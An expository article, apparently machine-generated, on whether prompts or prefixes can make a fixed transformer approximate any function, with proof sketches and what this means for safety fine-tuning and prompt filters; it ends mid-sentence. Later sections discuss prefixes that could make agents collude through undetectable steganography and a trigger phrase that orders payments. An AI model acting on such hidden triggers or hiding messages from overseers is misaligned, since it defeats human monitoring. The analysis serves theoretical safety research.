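# Can a prompt make a fixed transformer do anything? Theory, limits and consequences for safety measures

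## What a prompt, a soft prompt and a prefix can change in a fixed transformer

A transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, and nearly every large language model in use today is one. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and a large model has billions of them. After deployment the weights usually stay fixed, and users can influence the model only through its input. Prompting means choosing that input to get a particular behaviour. It is now the usual way to adapt a language model to a new task because it needs no retraining, but theorists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how far it can go.

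In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) asked whether changing only the input can modify a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. They gave a qualified yes by constructing a transformer that, given a suitable prefix, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. If the same were true of the models that companies deploy, training could never guarantee that a model will not produce a given kind of output, because some input would still produce it. They therefore wonder whether undesirable behaviour in a transformer can be prevented at all, but add that "whether these theoretical risks could manifest in realistic pretrained models remains an open problem".

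The question matters mainly for two safety measures, safety fine-tuning and prompt filters. Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a model refuse or avoid undesirable outputs. It changes the weights, but the result is another transformer with fixed weights, so the same question applies to it. A prompt filter is a separate check, sometimes itself a language model, that blocks some inputs before they reach the main model. It leaves the model unchanged but narrows the set of prompts a user can give it. A proof that every behaviour has some prompt that produces it would bear directly on safety fine-tuning. To apply the proof to a filtered model, one would also have to know whether the filter lets that prompt through.

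### Tokens, layers and one attention head

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector (a list of real numbers), and the model adds information about the token's position in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The model uses the last vector of the final layer to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then selects a next token, appends it to the sequence and starts again.

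In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (first released in October 2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi point out that a transformer does not separate the operator's standing instructions, the user's input and the model's own response. All of them are positions in one sequence, and each position can attend to any earlier one.

An attention block consists of one or more heads that work in parallel. Take a single head, and suppose that $N$ prefix vectors $p_1,\dots,p_N$ come before $T$ content vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$. (The content tokens are the part of the input that the prefix precedes, such as the user's question.) In their universality paper Petrov and colleagues write the head's output at the $k$-th content position as

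$$u_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_k^\top H p_i}\,W_V p_i+\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{x_k^\top H x_j}\,W_V x_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_k^\top H p_i}+\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{x_k^\top H x_j}}$$

The matrix $H$ combines the standard query and key matrices, and $W_V$ is the value matrix. Both are part of the fixed weights. The product $x_k^\top H x_j$ scores how much position $j$ matters to position $k$. Exponentiation makes the scores positive, and dividing by their total turns them into shares that add up to one. The output is an average of the vectors $W_V p_i$ and $W_V x_j$, each weighted by its share. Someone who controls the prefix can set only the $p_i$ in this formula.

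A case small enough to do by hand shows what that control amounts to. Let the vectors have two coordinates, let $W_V$ be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let $H$ be the identity multiplied by $\ln 2$. Then $e^{x^\top H y}$ is simply 2 raised to the power of the dot product of $x$ and $y$. The content is $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$, and the output of interest is the one at the second position. Without a prefix, $x_1$ gets the score $2^0=1$ and $x_2$ gets $2^1=2$, so their shares are 1/3 and 2/3 and the output is (0.33, 0.67). Now put the single prefix vector $p=(5,0)$ in front. Its dot product with $x_2$ is 0, so its score is 1 and the total rises from 3 to 4. The output becomes ¼(5, 0) + ¼(1, 0) + ½(0, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). Other choices of $p$ work out in the same way:

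| Prefix vector | Share of the prefix | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Output at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | (0.33, 0.67) |
| (5, 0) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| (−3, 0) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 3) | 8/11 | 1/11 | 2/11 | (0.09, 2.36) |

The prefix vector acts through its score, which determines how much attention it gets, and its value, which determines where the output moves. With (−3, 0), the first coordinate turns negative, which no average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ could make it do. With (0, 3), the prefix takes most of the attention and the content contributes almost nothing to the output. In every row, $x_2$ still gets exactly twice as much attention as $x_1$, and the case for strict limits on prompting starts from that fact. But the head's output then passes through MLPs and further layers, where even a small shift might have increasingly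 complex effects, as Petrov (2025) remarks in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*.

### Hard prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

A hard prompt, the kind people type into a chatbot, is a sequence of ordinary vocabulary tokens placed before the input. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen real vectors placed before the input at the first layer, and these need not correspond to any token. A prefix also consists of freely chosen vectors, but at every attention layer. Prefix-tuning is the search for a good prefix, normally by the same gradient methods used to train a network.

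Anything that a hard prompt does, a soft prompt can do as well: one takes the embedding vectors of the prompt's tokens and supplies them directly. A prefix can likewise imitate any soft prompt. Run the soft prompt through the model, record the vectors that the model computes at the prompt's positions in each layer, and use those as the prefix. (In a model where each position draws only on earlier ones, as in ordinary language models, these vectors do not depend on the content that follows, so one recording serves for every question.)

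In general, a soft prompt can't be converted into an equivalent text prompt, nor a prefix into an equivalent soft prompt. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens supplies only 32,000 points in a continuous space, and most soft vectors match none of them. A soft prompt sets only first-layer vectors, from which the fixed weights compute the deeper layers, while a prefix sets vectors at every layer separately. Petrov and colleagues summarise this in their 2023 paper as a hierarchy, with prompting at the bottom and prefix-tuning at the top.

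Counting shows how large the first gap can be. Suppose that a vocabulary has $V$ tokens, that the user sends one token and that the model replies with one. There are $V^V$ possible rules from question to reply, but a single hard token in front of the question can select at most $V$ of them, because it can take only $V$ values. For a three-token vocabulary, that is 3 rules out of 27. A single soft vector can select any of the 27. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer, with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP, in which the soft vector lists the desired replies to tokens 1, 2 and 3, each divided by 3. The network extracts the entry that matches the question.

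A longer hard prompt makes up for some of this. A hard prompt of $n$ tokens can take $V^n$ values, so counting alone no longer rules out full control of one-token replies to one-token questions once $n$ reaches $V$, which is 32,000 for LLaMA-7B. The same paper also reports a comparison of hard and soft prompts on LLaMA-7B. Prompting the model with each token of its vocabulary in turn gave 24,426 distinct completions, while a non-exhaustive search over values of one soft vector found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences.

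A prefix can imitate any soft or hard prompt, so if no prefix can make a given model do something, no soft or hard prompt can either. But if some prefix can, a hard prompt that does the same may not exist. Petrov and colleagues sketch a way to turn prefixes into tokens, but it takes a further argument, makes the prompt longer and works only if the model has suitable weights.

These methods also differ in who can use them. Ordinary users of a chat service can send only hard prompts. Inserting soft prompts or prefixes requires access to the model's internals, and a person who has a copy of the weights can usually retrain them too, so prompting is the lesser concern in that case. Some researchers have called on companies that offer models as a service to accept prefixes from customers, which would give outsiders the stronger form of control.

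### Approximating every function with one set of weights

Whether a prompt can make a model do "anything" depends on what "anything" means, and the usual definition comes from approximation theory. It starts with a class of target functions, such as all continuous functions on some bounded region. An architecture is a universal approximator for the class if, for every function in it and every error tolerance $\epsilon>0$, some model size and choice of weights keep the model's output within $\epsilon$ of the function at every input. Mathematicians proved around 1989 that networks with a single hidden layer have this property. Petrov describes it as necessary for deep learning to work but not sufficient, since it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

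In this classical setting each target function has weights of its own. A fixed transformer offers no such freedom, and so Petrov defines a different property, universal in-context approximation. It holds when one fixed model can approximate every function in the class, to any precision, by a change of prompt alone. Write $M_\theta(x)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and $M_\theta(P,x)$ for its output when the prompt $P$ precedes $x$. The definitions are then:

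- Universal approximation: for every $f$ and every $\epsilon$ there exists $\theta$ such that $|M_\theta(x)-f(x)|\le\epsilon$ for all $x$.
- Universal in-context approximation: there exists $\theta$ such that for every $f$ and every $\epsilon$ there exists $P$ with $|M_\theta(P,x)-f(x)|\le\epsilon$ for all $x$.

The prompt may depend on the function and the precision but not on the input $x$, since otherwise it could simply contain the answer for each $x$. In classical approximation theory, a smaller error requires a larger network, but here the network stays the same size and the prompt gets longer. A bound on the prompt length that suffices for a given error is called an approximation rate, or a Jackson-type bound, and is more informative than a proof that some prompt exists.

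Much of the dispute depends on where "there exists" appears in these sentences, as a toy model shows. Let the model have one weight $a$, let the prompt be one number $p$, and let the targets be all functions $f(x)=cx$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. If the model computes $apx$, any nonzero weight works, because the prompt $p=c/a$ gives the target exactly. If it computes $px+(a-1)$, only $a=1$ works, because at $x=0$ the output is $a-1$ whatever the prompt. Both architectures satisfy the definition, since in both some weight exists for which every target has a prompt. But someone given the second model with a weight trained for another purpose would almost certainly be unable to prompt it to compute the targets.

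The universality theorem of Petrov and colleagues proves only that suitable weights exist. By their definition, a class of prefixed attention heads is universal if prefixes suffice for at least one pair $(H, W_V)$, and they note that their "pretrained" transformers are constructed, not trained. The theorem still improves on a 2023 universality result by Wang and colleagues, which requires choosing the precision first and building the model to match. Petrov objects in his thesis that the weights in that earlier result depend on $\epsilon$ and the network must deepen as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so no single model works for every precision.

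*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) extends the earlier results from some weights to almost all random weights. It proves that if the weights of a one-layer attention network are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and never trained, then with probability one soft prompts can steer the network towards any function in a broad class. The class consists of Hölder functions on a compact manifold, which cannot change too abruptly from one point to the next. In terms of the toy example, this puts the one-layer network closer to $apx$ than to $px+(a-1)$. Earlier work depended on particular weights that training might never find or even come near, and Hsu and Lai offer their result as a remedy. However, a result about almost all random weights does not settle the matter for trained ones, because training moves weights to unusual values by design,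 and nothing in the $apx$ model prevents it from moving $a$ to zero.

A deployed model's weights are already set to a particular $\theta$, so the question is which functions prompts can make that model compute. Petrov and colleagues leave this question open and call it considerably more difficult than their own. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, also treats it as unknown whether gradient descent on typical data produces universal in-context approximation, and hence whether real models are likely to have it.

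The order of the quantifiers also explains why a limit and a later universality theorem by the same three authors do not contradict each other. The limit, that a prefix cannot change how a head divides its attention over the content, holds for all weights. The universality theorem needs only some weights, and it does not require that division to change. The authors did have to change the conclusion they had drawn from the limit. In the 2023 preprint, Petrov and colleagues called soft prompting and prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. In the thesis version, Petrov writes "potentially less expressive" and recounts that he looked for a pair of functions that no single transformer could be prompted to compute both of, but failed to find one.

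### Whether a prompt exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether it does harm

These are separate questions, and the theorems so far concern only existence. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit for hard prompts of polynomial length, meaning no longer than a constant times some fixed power of the length of the longest answer. When answers can be any length, there are sets of questions for which no transformer has such a prompt for every possible set of answers. Such prompts do exist if the length of the answers is capped and the transformer is built around the questions in advance.

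Finding a good prompt can be computationally hard. Yu and colleagues show that, for a given transformer and a finite list of questions with desired answers, it is NP-complete to decide whether some polynomial-length hard prompt achieves a given loss (a measure of how improbable the model makes the desired answers). A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in all cases. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a transformer and a task, so that a good prompt exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution. The result holds even for a single question with a single answer. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

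NP-completeness concerns the worst case, which here includes transformers built to make the search difficult, so it would be a mistake to treat this result as protection. The search may still be easy on the models people use, and Yu and colleagues note that optimisation finds effective hard prompts in practice.

A failed search for a prompt is hard to interpret, because a suitable prompt may not exist or the search may have missed it. In the experiments of *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), soft prompts consistently improved a pretrained network's predictions on a target task but could not reprogram it to arbitrary targets. For instance, a network that had learned to predict tosses of coins with uniformly random bias did not become an optimal predictor for a mixture of two particular coins. The paper's Bayesian theory of prompting predicts this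 failure, which gives a reason independent of the search to think that no suitable prompt exists. However, according to the paper, it is unclear how far the theory extends to soft prompts.

The risk of harm depends on more than whether a prompt can produce a behaviour. A universality theorem applies equally to all functions, and in the known constructions the prompt itself contains the target function. The soft vector in the three-token example is the table of replies, and in the proof by Petrov and colleagues each prefix vector stores the value of the target function at one location. A person who lacks some piece of dangerous technical knowledge cannot write such a prefix, because writing it requires that knowledge. A prompt that elicits a behaviour the weights already support would help that person, but a theorem about constructed weights is no evidence for or against such elicitation in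 a given model.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from actions rather than information. An agent (a language model that acts through software tools) could do damage by carrying out instructions even if their author fully understood them. For example, Petrov and colleagues mention that agents built on transformers might be technically able to collude in ways that nobody can detect or interpret.

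## The case that a long enough prefix can make one fixed transformer compute any function

The universality proof by Petrov and colleagues starts from the smallest case that still uses attention: a single content vector $x$, a single attention head and $N$ prefix vectors. The target is an arbitrary continuous function $f$. The prefix lists the values of $f$ at many points, and the head estimates $f(x)$ by averaging these values, with more weight on those at points near $x$. An attention head already computes a weighted average, so the proof still has to show that the weights can fall off with distance in the right way, and that one choice of the matrices $H$ and $W_V$ works for every $f$ and every precision.

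### Prefix vectors as control points

In a real head, the same prefix vector determines both a score and a value. Petrov and colleagues first relax this and let position $k$ of the prefix carry two separate vectors. The vector $p_k^\alpha$ is a control point, which marks a location in the input space, and $p_k^\beta$ is the output wanted there. They also leave out the attention that $x$ pays to itself. The head then computes

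$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\langle x,\,p_k^\alpha\rangle}\,p_k^\beta}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\langle x,\,p_k^\alpha\rangle}}$$

where $\langle x,p\rangle$ is the dot product. Each exponential acts as a kernel, a weight that depends on how close two points are, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

In ordinary space, a larger dot product does not always mean a smaller distance. If $x=(1,0)$, a control point at (1, 0) coincides with $x$ and has dot product 1, while a control point at (3, 0) lies further away and has dot product 3. The farther point would dominate the average. The proof avoids this by keeping $x$ and all control points on the unit sphere $S^m$, the set of vectors of length 1 in $m+1$ dimensions. On the sphere, the dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it rises as they get closer. This restriction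 has some basis in practice, because layer normalisation, a rescaling step in modern transformers, also projects vectors onto a sphere.

Two control points are enough to see the formula at work. Put one at the north pole with the value +1 and the other at the south pole with the value −1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $x$ and the north pole. The two scores are $e^{\lambda\cos\theta}$ and $e^{-\lambda\cos\theta}$, and the output is

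$$\frac{e^{\lambda\cos\theta}-e^{-\lambda\cos\theta}}{e^{\lambda\cos\theta}+e^{-\lambda\cos\theta}}=\tanh(\lambda\cos\theta).$$

At $\lambda=5$ and $\theta=60°$ this is $\tanh(2.5)$, or 0.987. Other values show what $\lambda$ does:

| Angle from the north pole | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.762 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.462 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| 80° | 0.172 | 0.700 | 0.998 |
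| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

South of the equator, the numbers are the same but with the opposite sign. With a large $\lambda$, the head's output shows which hemisphere $x$ is in, and with a small $\lambda$ it changes gradually between the two. Swapping the values of the two prefix vectors reverses the output without changing the head's weights. Two prefix vectors can't do much more than this, and a more complicated function needs more of them.

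### From a few points to any continuous function

Petrov and colleagues prove the general case in two approximations and allow each of them half of the permitted error $\epsilon$. The first replaces $f$ with a blurred version of itself,

$$f_\lambda(x)=\frac{1}{w_m}\int_{S^m} c(\lambda)\,e^{\lambda\langle x,y\rangle}f(y)\,dy,$$

where $w_m$ is the surface area of the sphere and $c(\lambda)$ scales the weights so that their average is one. This is an average of $f$ over the whole sphere, concentrated around $x$. The weighting is the von Mises–Fisher kernel, the sphere's counterpart of the bell curve. As $\lambda$ grows, the kernel narrows and $f_\lambda$ approaches $f$.

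Ng and Kwong proved that convergence in 2022 but did not give a rate. To find how large $\lambda$ must be, Petrov and colleagues compare $f$ with its best polynomial approximation on the sphere. This polynomial is a sum of spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves on a line, and the kernel changes each harmonic only by shrinking it. This lets them bound the total blur, and they find that a $\lambda$ of order $\epsilon^{-4}$ is enough.

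The second approximation turns the integral into a finite sum. Cut the sphere into $N$ cells of equal area, so small that neither $f$ nor the kernel varies much inside any of them, and place one control point in each. The integral is then close to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c(\lambda)}{N}\,e^{\lambda\langle x,\,p_k^\alpha\rangle}f(p_k^\alpha).$$

This expression has no denominator, whereas attention always divides by the sum of the scores. When control points cover the sphere evenly, that sum is close to $N/c(\lambda)$ for every $x$, so dividing by it supplies the factor $c(\lambda)/N$ that the expression requires. The prefix then only has to contain the value of the target function at each control point, $p_k^\beta=f(p_k^\alpha)$. This is Theorem 2 of the paper.

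Statisticians have used the same formula since 1964 as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the value at a new point $x$ by a weighted average of known values at nearby points $p$. They usually use a Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-p\|^2/2h^2}$, with bandwidth $h$. For vectors of length 1, $\|x-p\|^2=2-2\langle x,p\rangle$, so this kernel equals the attention kernel with $\lambda=1/h^2$, up to a constant factor that cancels. Hsu and Lai base their theorem about random weights on the same estimator. They solve a system of linear equations to find soft prompt vectors whose scores match the Gaussian ones under whatever weights the network has.

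### One head of triple width

The argument so far has used a head with separate vectors for scores and values, which no transformer has. Lemma 3 recovers an ordinary head by making it three times as wide. Its vectors have $3(m+1)$ coordinates, in three blocks of $m+1$. The content vector fills the first block and leaves the others at zero, while a prefix vector stores its control point in the second block and its value in the third:

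$$x\mapsto\begin{pmatrix}x\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad p_k=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ \lambda p_k^\alpha\\ p_k^\beta\end{pmatrix}$$

The fixed matrices are

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}MI&I&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&I\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ is a negative number of large size.

In $H$, the identity block in the top row pairs the content vector with the second block of a prefix vector, which gives the score $\lambda\langle x,p_k^\alpha\rangle$. The block $MI$ pairs the content vector with itself, which gives $M$ because $x$ has length 1, and the content vector's weight $e^M$ is close to zero. The identity block in $W_V$ copies the third block of each prefix vector, which holds the value, into the first block of the output. The content vector's third block is zero, so it adds nothing to the numerator.

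For the earlier example at 60° on a circle ($m=1$), the content vector is $(0.5, 0.87, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and the two prefix vectors are $(0,0,5,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,-5,0,-1,0)$. The scores are 2.5 and −2.5, their exponentials are 12.18 and 0.08, and the first output coordinate is again 0.987. If $M$ were 0, the content's own weight of 1 would be added to the denominator and lower this coordinate to 0.91.

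Neither matrix depends on the target function, and the prefix contains the sharpness $\lambda$, so reducing the error does not require different weights. For a single content vector, $M$ does not have to change either, although Petrov and colleagues let it tend to minus infinity. With many evenly placed control points, the prefix terms in the denominator add up to roughly $N$ or more, so even $M=0$ would disturb the output by only about one part in $N$.

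A less smooth function needs a larger $\lambda$ and hence prefix vectors with larger norms. Petrov and colleagues suggest that this explains why prefixes tend to have larger norms than ordinary token embeddings, as other researchers have found.

The resulting theorem is that one head of width $3(m+1)$, with these two matrices, can approximate any continuous function from $S^m$ to $(m+1)$-dimensional space. It assumes $m\ge 8$ because the proof counts cells using a classical bound on covering a ball with smaller balls, which holds only from that dimension on. The smallest head it covers therefore has width 27, and the circle above illustrates the mechanism but is not an instance of the theorem. The limit on attention among content tokens does not prevent this approximation, because the content attends to the prefix.

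### How long the prefix has to be

The theorem comes with an approximation rate. A prefix is long enough if its length is at least a number $N$ that grows as

$$N=O\!\left(\epsilon^{-10-14m-4m^2}\right).$$

The exponent comes from the bound on the number of cells used to approximate the integral by a sum. The required sharpness $\lambda$ grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$, and the steepest slope of the kernel grows as $\lambda^{1+m/2}$, which is $\epsilon^{-4-2m}$. To keep the sum within $\epsilon$ of the integral, the cells must shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$ divided by that slope, or $\epsilon^{5+2m}$. The proof bounds the number of cells by the inverse of this quantity raised to the power $2(m+1)$, which gives an exponent of $(5+2m)(2m+2) = 10+14m+4m^2$.

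At $m=8$, the smallest case the theorem covers, the exponent is $21\times18=378$. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by $2^{378}$, or about $6\times10^{113}$, which is far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. By comparison, Petrov and colleagues say that the number of parameters in a trained network usually grows as $\epsilon^{-m}$, which gives an exponent of 8.

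The rate is only an upper bound, so these figures do not show that prefixes must be this long. It also omits constants that depend on the dimension and the target function, so we cannot use it to calculate how many vectors are needed to reach an error of, say, 1%.

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be tight. In the lemma that counts cells, they replace a sharper estimate with a weaker one for convenience. Keeping the sharper estimate would halve the exponent, to 189.

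Other constructions give much smaller exponents. Hsu and Lai obtain an error of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ for a prompt of $n$ vectors, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the dimension of the domain and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures the smoothness of the target. If this is the squared error, as is usual for this rate, a target with $\alpha=1$ on an eight-dimensional domain needs a prompt that grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-10}$. The exponents 10 and 378 are not strictly comparable, because Hsu and Lai's guarantee is statistical and allows for noisy samples of the target. But the gap between them suggests that most of the larger one comes from the method of proof.

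One published universality construction, however, needs a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two input–output pairs of size 2, according to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025). The 2024 paper does not test whether training can find such prefixes, as Abbasi and Hooshmand point out in their survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025).

### From one vector to a sequence

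A language model's output at one position depends on the tokens at other positions. Petrov and colleagues begin the extension to sequences with element-wise functions, which apply the same function $g$ to each vector separately. They argue that the prefix for $g$ works unchanged because the block $MI$ stops content vectors from attending to each other.

This step has a gap as printed. The score between two different content vectors is $M\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$. If the vectors are more than 90° apart, their dot product is negative and the score becomes very large and positive. The content then receives nearly all the attention, which pulls the output towards zero. Adding a coordinate that is 1 in every content vector and 0 in every prefix vector, and letting $M$ act only on that coordinate, fixes this. The score between any two content vectors is then $M$.

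For general functions from $T$ input vectors to $T$ output vectors, the authors turn to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that sums and compositions of one-variable functions can express any continuous function of several variables. The authors use a version that Schmidt-Hieber published in 2021, in which

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=g\!\left(3\sum_{p=1}^{d}3^{-p}\,\psi(x_p)\right).$$

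The inner function $\psi$ is the same for every $f$, and only the outer function $g$ depends on the target.

The formula works by interleaving digits. Suppose $d=2$, $x_1=1/2$ and $x_2=1/4$, which are 0.10 and 0.01 in binary. The function $\psi$ turns each binary 1 into a ternary 2 and spaces the digits out, and the weighted sum puts the digits of one number in the gaps between the digits of the other. This gives the ternary number 0.2002, or about 0.691. This single number contains both inputs, so a function $g$ of one variable can compute the output from it.

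In the transformer, the first attention layer applies $\psi$ to every coordinate of every content vector. An MLP then reduces each vector to one number, using the weights $3^{-1},\dots,3^{-(m+1)}$. Another MLP multiplies the number at position $i$ by $3^{-(i-1)(m+1)}$, so that each token's digits get their own places. It can do this only because each vector also contains a position encoding, extra coordinates that record the vector's position in the sequence. The second attention layer adds these numbers into a single number $R$, which encodes the whole sequence.

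Every output position still needs its own function of $R$. The construction adds one attention layer for each position, and the position encodings let each layer change only its own position. The construction therefore uses $T+2$ attention layers for $T$ tokens. This number does not depend on the precision, but it does depend on the sequence length, so each length has its own fixed transformer. In his thesis, Petrov reduces the depth to three layers. The last layer either has $T$ heads or computes one combined function that depends on the position encoding. The combined function can be arbitrarily steep, and the rate above implies that steeper functions need longer prefixes.

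This part of the proof is weaker than the single-head theorem because Petrov and colleagues apply their result for continuous functions to both $\psi$ and $g$, and $\psi$ is not continuous. They state that both functions are Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are bounded. In the two-variable example, however, $\psi$ jumps from about 0.083 to 0.667 as its argument passes 1/2, where the first binary digit changes from 0 to 1. No continuous function can closely approximate $\psi$ on both sides of that jump. The construction could still keep the average error small, since the larger jumps affect only narrow bands of inputs. Kolmogorov's original inner functions are continuous and might restore the full claim, but they would require $2d+1$ sums instead of one.

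Precision is also a practical obstacle. With $T=1000$ and $m=8$, storing just the first binary digit of every coordinate takes 9,000 ternary digits, while a 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about fifteen. Petrov and colleagues think the sequence construction is highly unlikely to occur in transformers trained on real data. They find the element-wise one more plausible and conjecture that prefixes work in practice by changing how a model processes single tokens, while the attention patterns learned in training continue to mix information between tokens. They add that a designer could guarantee element-wise universality by building one head of the Lemma 3 type into every layer.

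### Other routes to universality

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, had already proved a universality theorem with a construction that relies on memorisation. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid with spacing $\delta$, which leaves only finitely many functions, and the prompt serves as an index that picks one of them. A "meta-transformer" stores the output for every combination of function and input. Its first layers round the input, its attention layers give each combination of prompt and input a unique code, and its last layers translate the code into the stored output.

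The number of functions grows extremely fast. If the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and $\delta=1/4$, there are four grid points and $4^4=256$ functions. For a sequence of two vectors with two coordinates each, there are 256 grid points and $256^{256}$ functions, roughly $10^{616}$. A smaller error needs a finer grid and therefore a deeper network. Petrov and colleagues put the depth at $O(T\epsilon^{-m})$, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* calls the resulting models unrealistically large. Still, the theorem of Wang and colleagues covers whole sequences directly, with an error averaged over all inputs, and does not need $\psi$ to be continuous.

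Hu and colleagues later used a smaller architecture in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (2025). *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hu's construction needs one self-attention layer and two feed-forward layers, but that it too requires fixing the error tolerance first and then building the transformer to suit it.

Nakada and colleagues use the prompt to specify a second neural network. As the transformer generates its output vector by vector, it works through the layers of this "virtual" network, whose configuration it reads from the prompt. For functions of $p$ variables that are $\beta$ times differentiable, a prompt length of order $\epsilon^{-p/(2\beta)}$ is enough to reach error $\epsilon$. With eight variables and $\beta=1$, this is $\epsilon^{-4}$, and smoother functions have a smaller exponent. With a special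 activation function in the first layer, a finite number of prompt tokens is enough for any precision, but only if one real coordinate can hold unlimited detail. The construction also replaces the softmax in attention with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

| Construction | What the prompt contains | What changes when the error must shrink |
|---|---|---|
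| Wang and colleagues | An index into a list of all functions on a grid | The network becomes deeper |
| Petrov and colleagues | Values of the target at control points | The prefix becomes longer |
| Nakada and colleagues | The configuration of a virtual network | The prompt becomes longer |
| Hsu and Lai | Vectors that reproduce a kernel average under random weights | The prompt becomes longer |

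All of these proofs depend on attention, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* noted in April 2024 that they do not carry over to recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. Later that year, Petrov, Lamb and colleagues extended the result to recurrent networks in *Universal In-Context Approximation by Prompting Fully Recurrent Models*, which is also a chapter of Petrov's thesis. They devised a small programming language and a compiler that translates its programs into the weights of a recurrent network, and used them to prove universal in-context approximation for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs (an older design with gates that control the memory) and the newer state space models. Petrov thinks that these may achieve it more efficiently than transformers. Replacing attention with recurrence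 would therefore not, by itself, rule out universality, because the weights of a recurrent network can also act as a general-purpose interpreter that runs the prompt as its program.

### What the author of the prefix must already know

Whoever writes the prefix must already have the answers, so the worry of Petrov and colleagues that nobody can fully prevent undesirable behaviour in a transformer has less force where the danger lies in information. This is an inference from Theorem 2, not a point that Petrov and colleagues make. The proof requires the writer to know $f$ at $N$ points close enough together that $f$ changes little between them. If $f$ maps questions about a dangerous procedure to correct answers, the writer needs correct answers to a dense sample of those questions, and the model only interpolates between neighbouring points.

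A cleverer construction is unlikely to need less knowledge of the function if the model is universal and favours no function over another. To single out one of $C$ functions, a prompt has to carry at least $\log_2 C$ bits. In the construction of Wang and colleagues, the prompt looks like a mere index, but it comes from the same grid as the inputs and must have enough possible values to number every function. In the example with four grid points, that takes at least four prompt entries, as many as it takes to write down the function's four values. The prompt of Nakada and colleagues encodes a network that computes $f$, so somebody has to obtain that network first.

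Whoever writes the prefix can know the values of $f$ without understanding them. They could copy the values from another system that computes $f$, but that system already provides whatever the prefix would. They could also adjust the prefix by trial and error until the outputs pass some test, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. The information then comes from the test, and the transformer only records it. An ordinary small network trained against the same test would do equally well. The universality theorems therefore add little to what the prefix writer could do without the model, at least for harm that consists in disclosing something.

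This argument fails for harm that comes from a model's actions. For example, an agent might have permission to make payments, and a function might order a transfer whenever a certain phrase appears in an incoming message. Anyone could write that function, but they would lack the agent's permission to make payments. Someone who controls the agent's behaviour can use that permission.

Prefixes could also help agents collude. Petrov and colleagues refer to research on perfectly secure steganography, which hides messages in content so that no statistical test can tell it from innocent content. If prefixes made two agents encode and decode such messages, inspecting the weights would reveal nothing unusual, because they would be the same as in every other copy of the model. The designer's complete knowledge of the code would not protect anyone else.

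In such cases, how much the theorem matters depends on who can supply the prefix. Anyone with access to an agent's internals could just as easily replace the agent with their own program, and whether the theorem holds for text that outsiders can send is a separate question. Besides, an ordinary language model may follow a short rule such as "when this phrase appears, make a payment" when told to in plain words. If it does, what the model learned in training explains why, and no universality theorem is needed.

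## The case that prompts only draw on what a model has already learned

Petrov and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills that a model acquired in training, but cannot teach it a completely new one. They later proved something close to the opposite, that a prefix can make one transformer approximate any continuous function. The 2023 argument starts from a property of attention that holds whatever the model's weights, then turns to experiments in which small transformers learned some tasks from a prefix and failed at others.

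### Attention to the content keeps its proportions

Without a prefix, the share of attention that position $i$ gives to content position $j$ is

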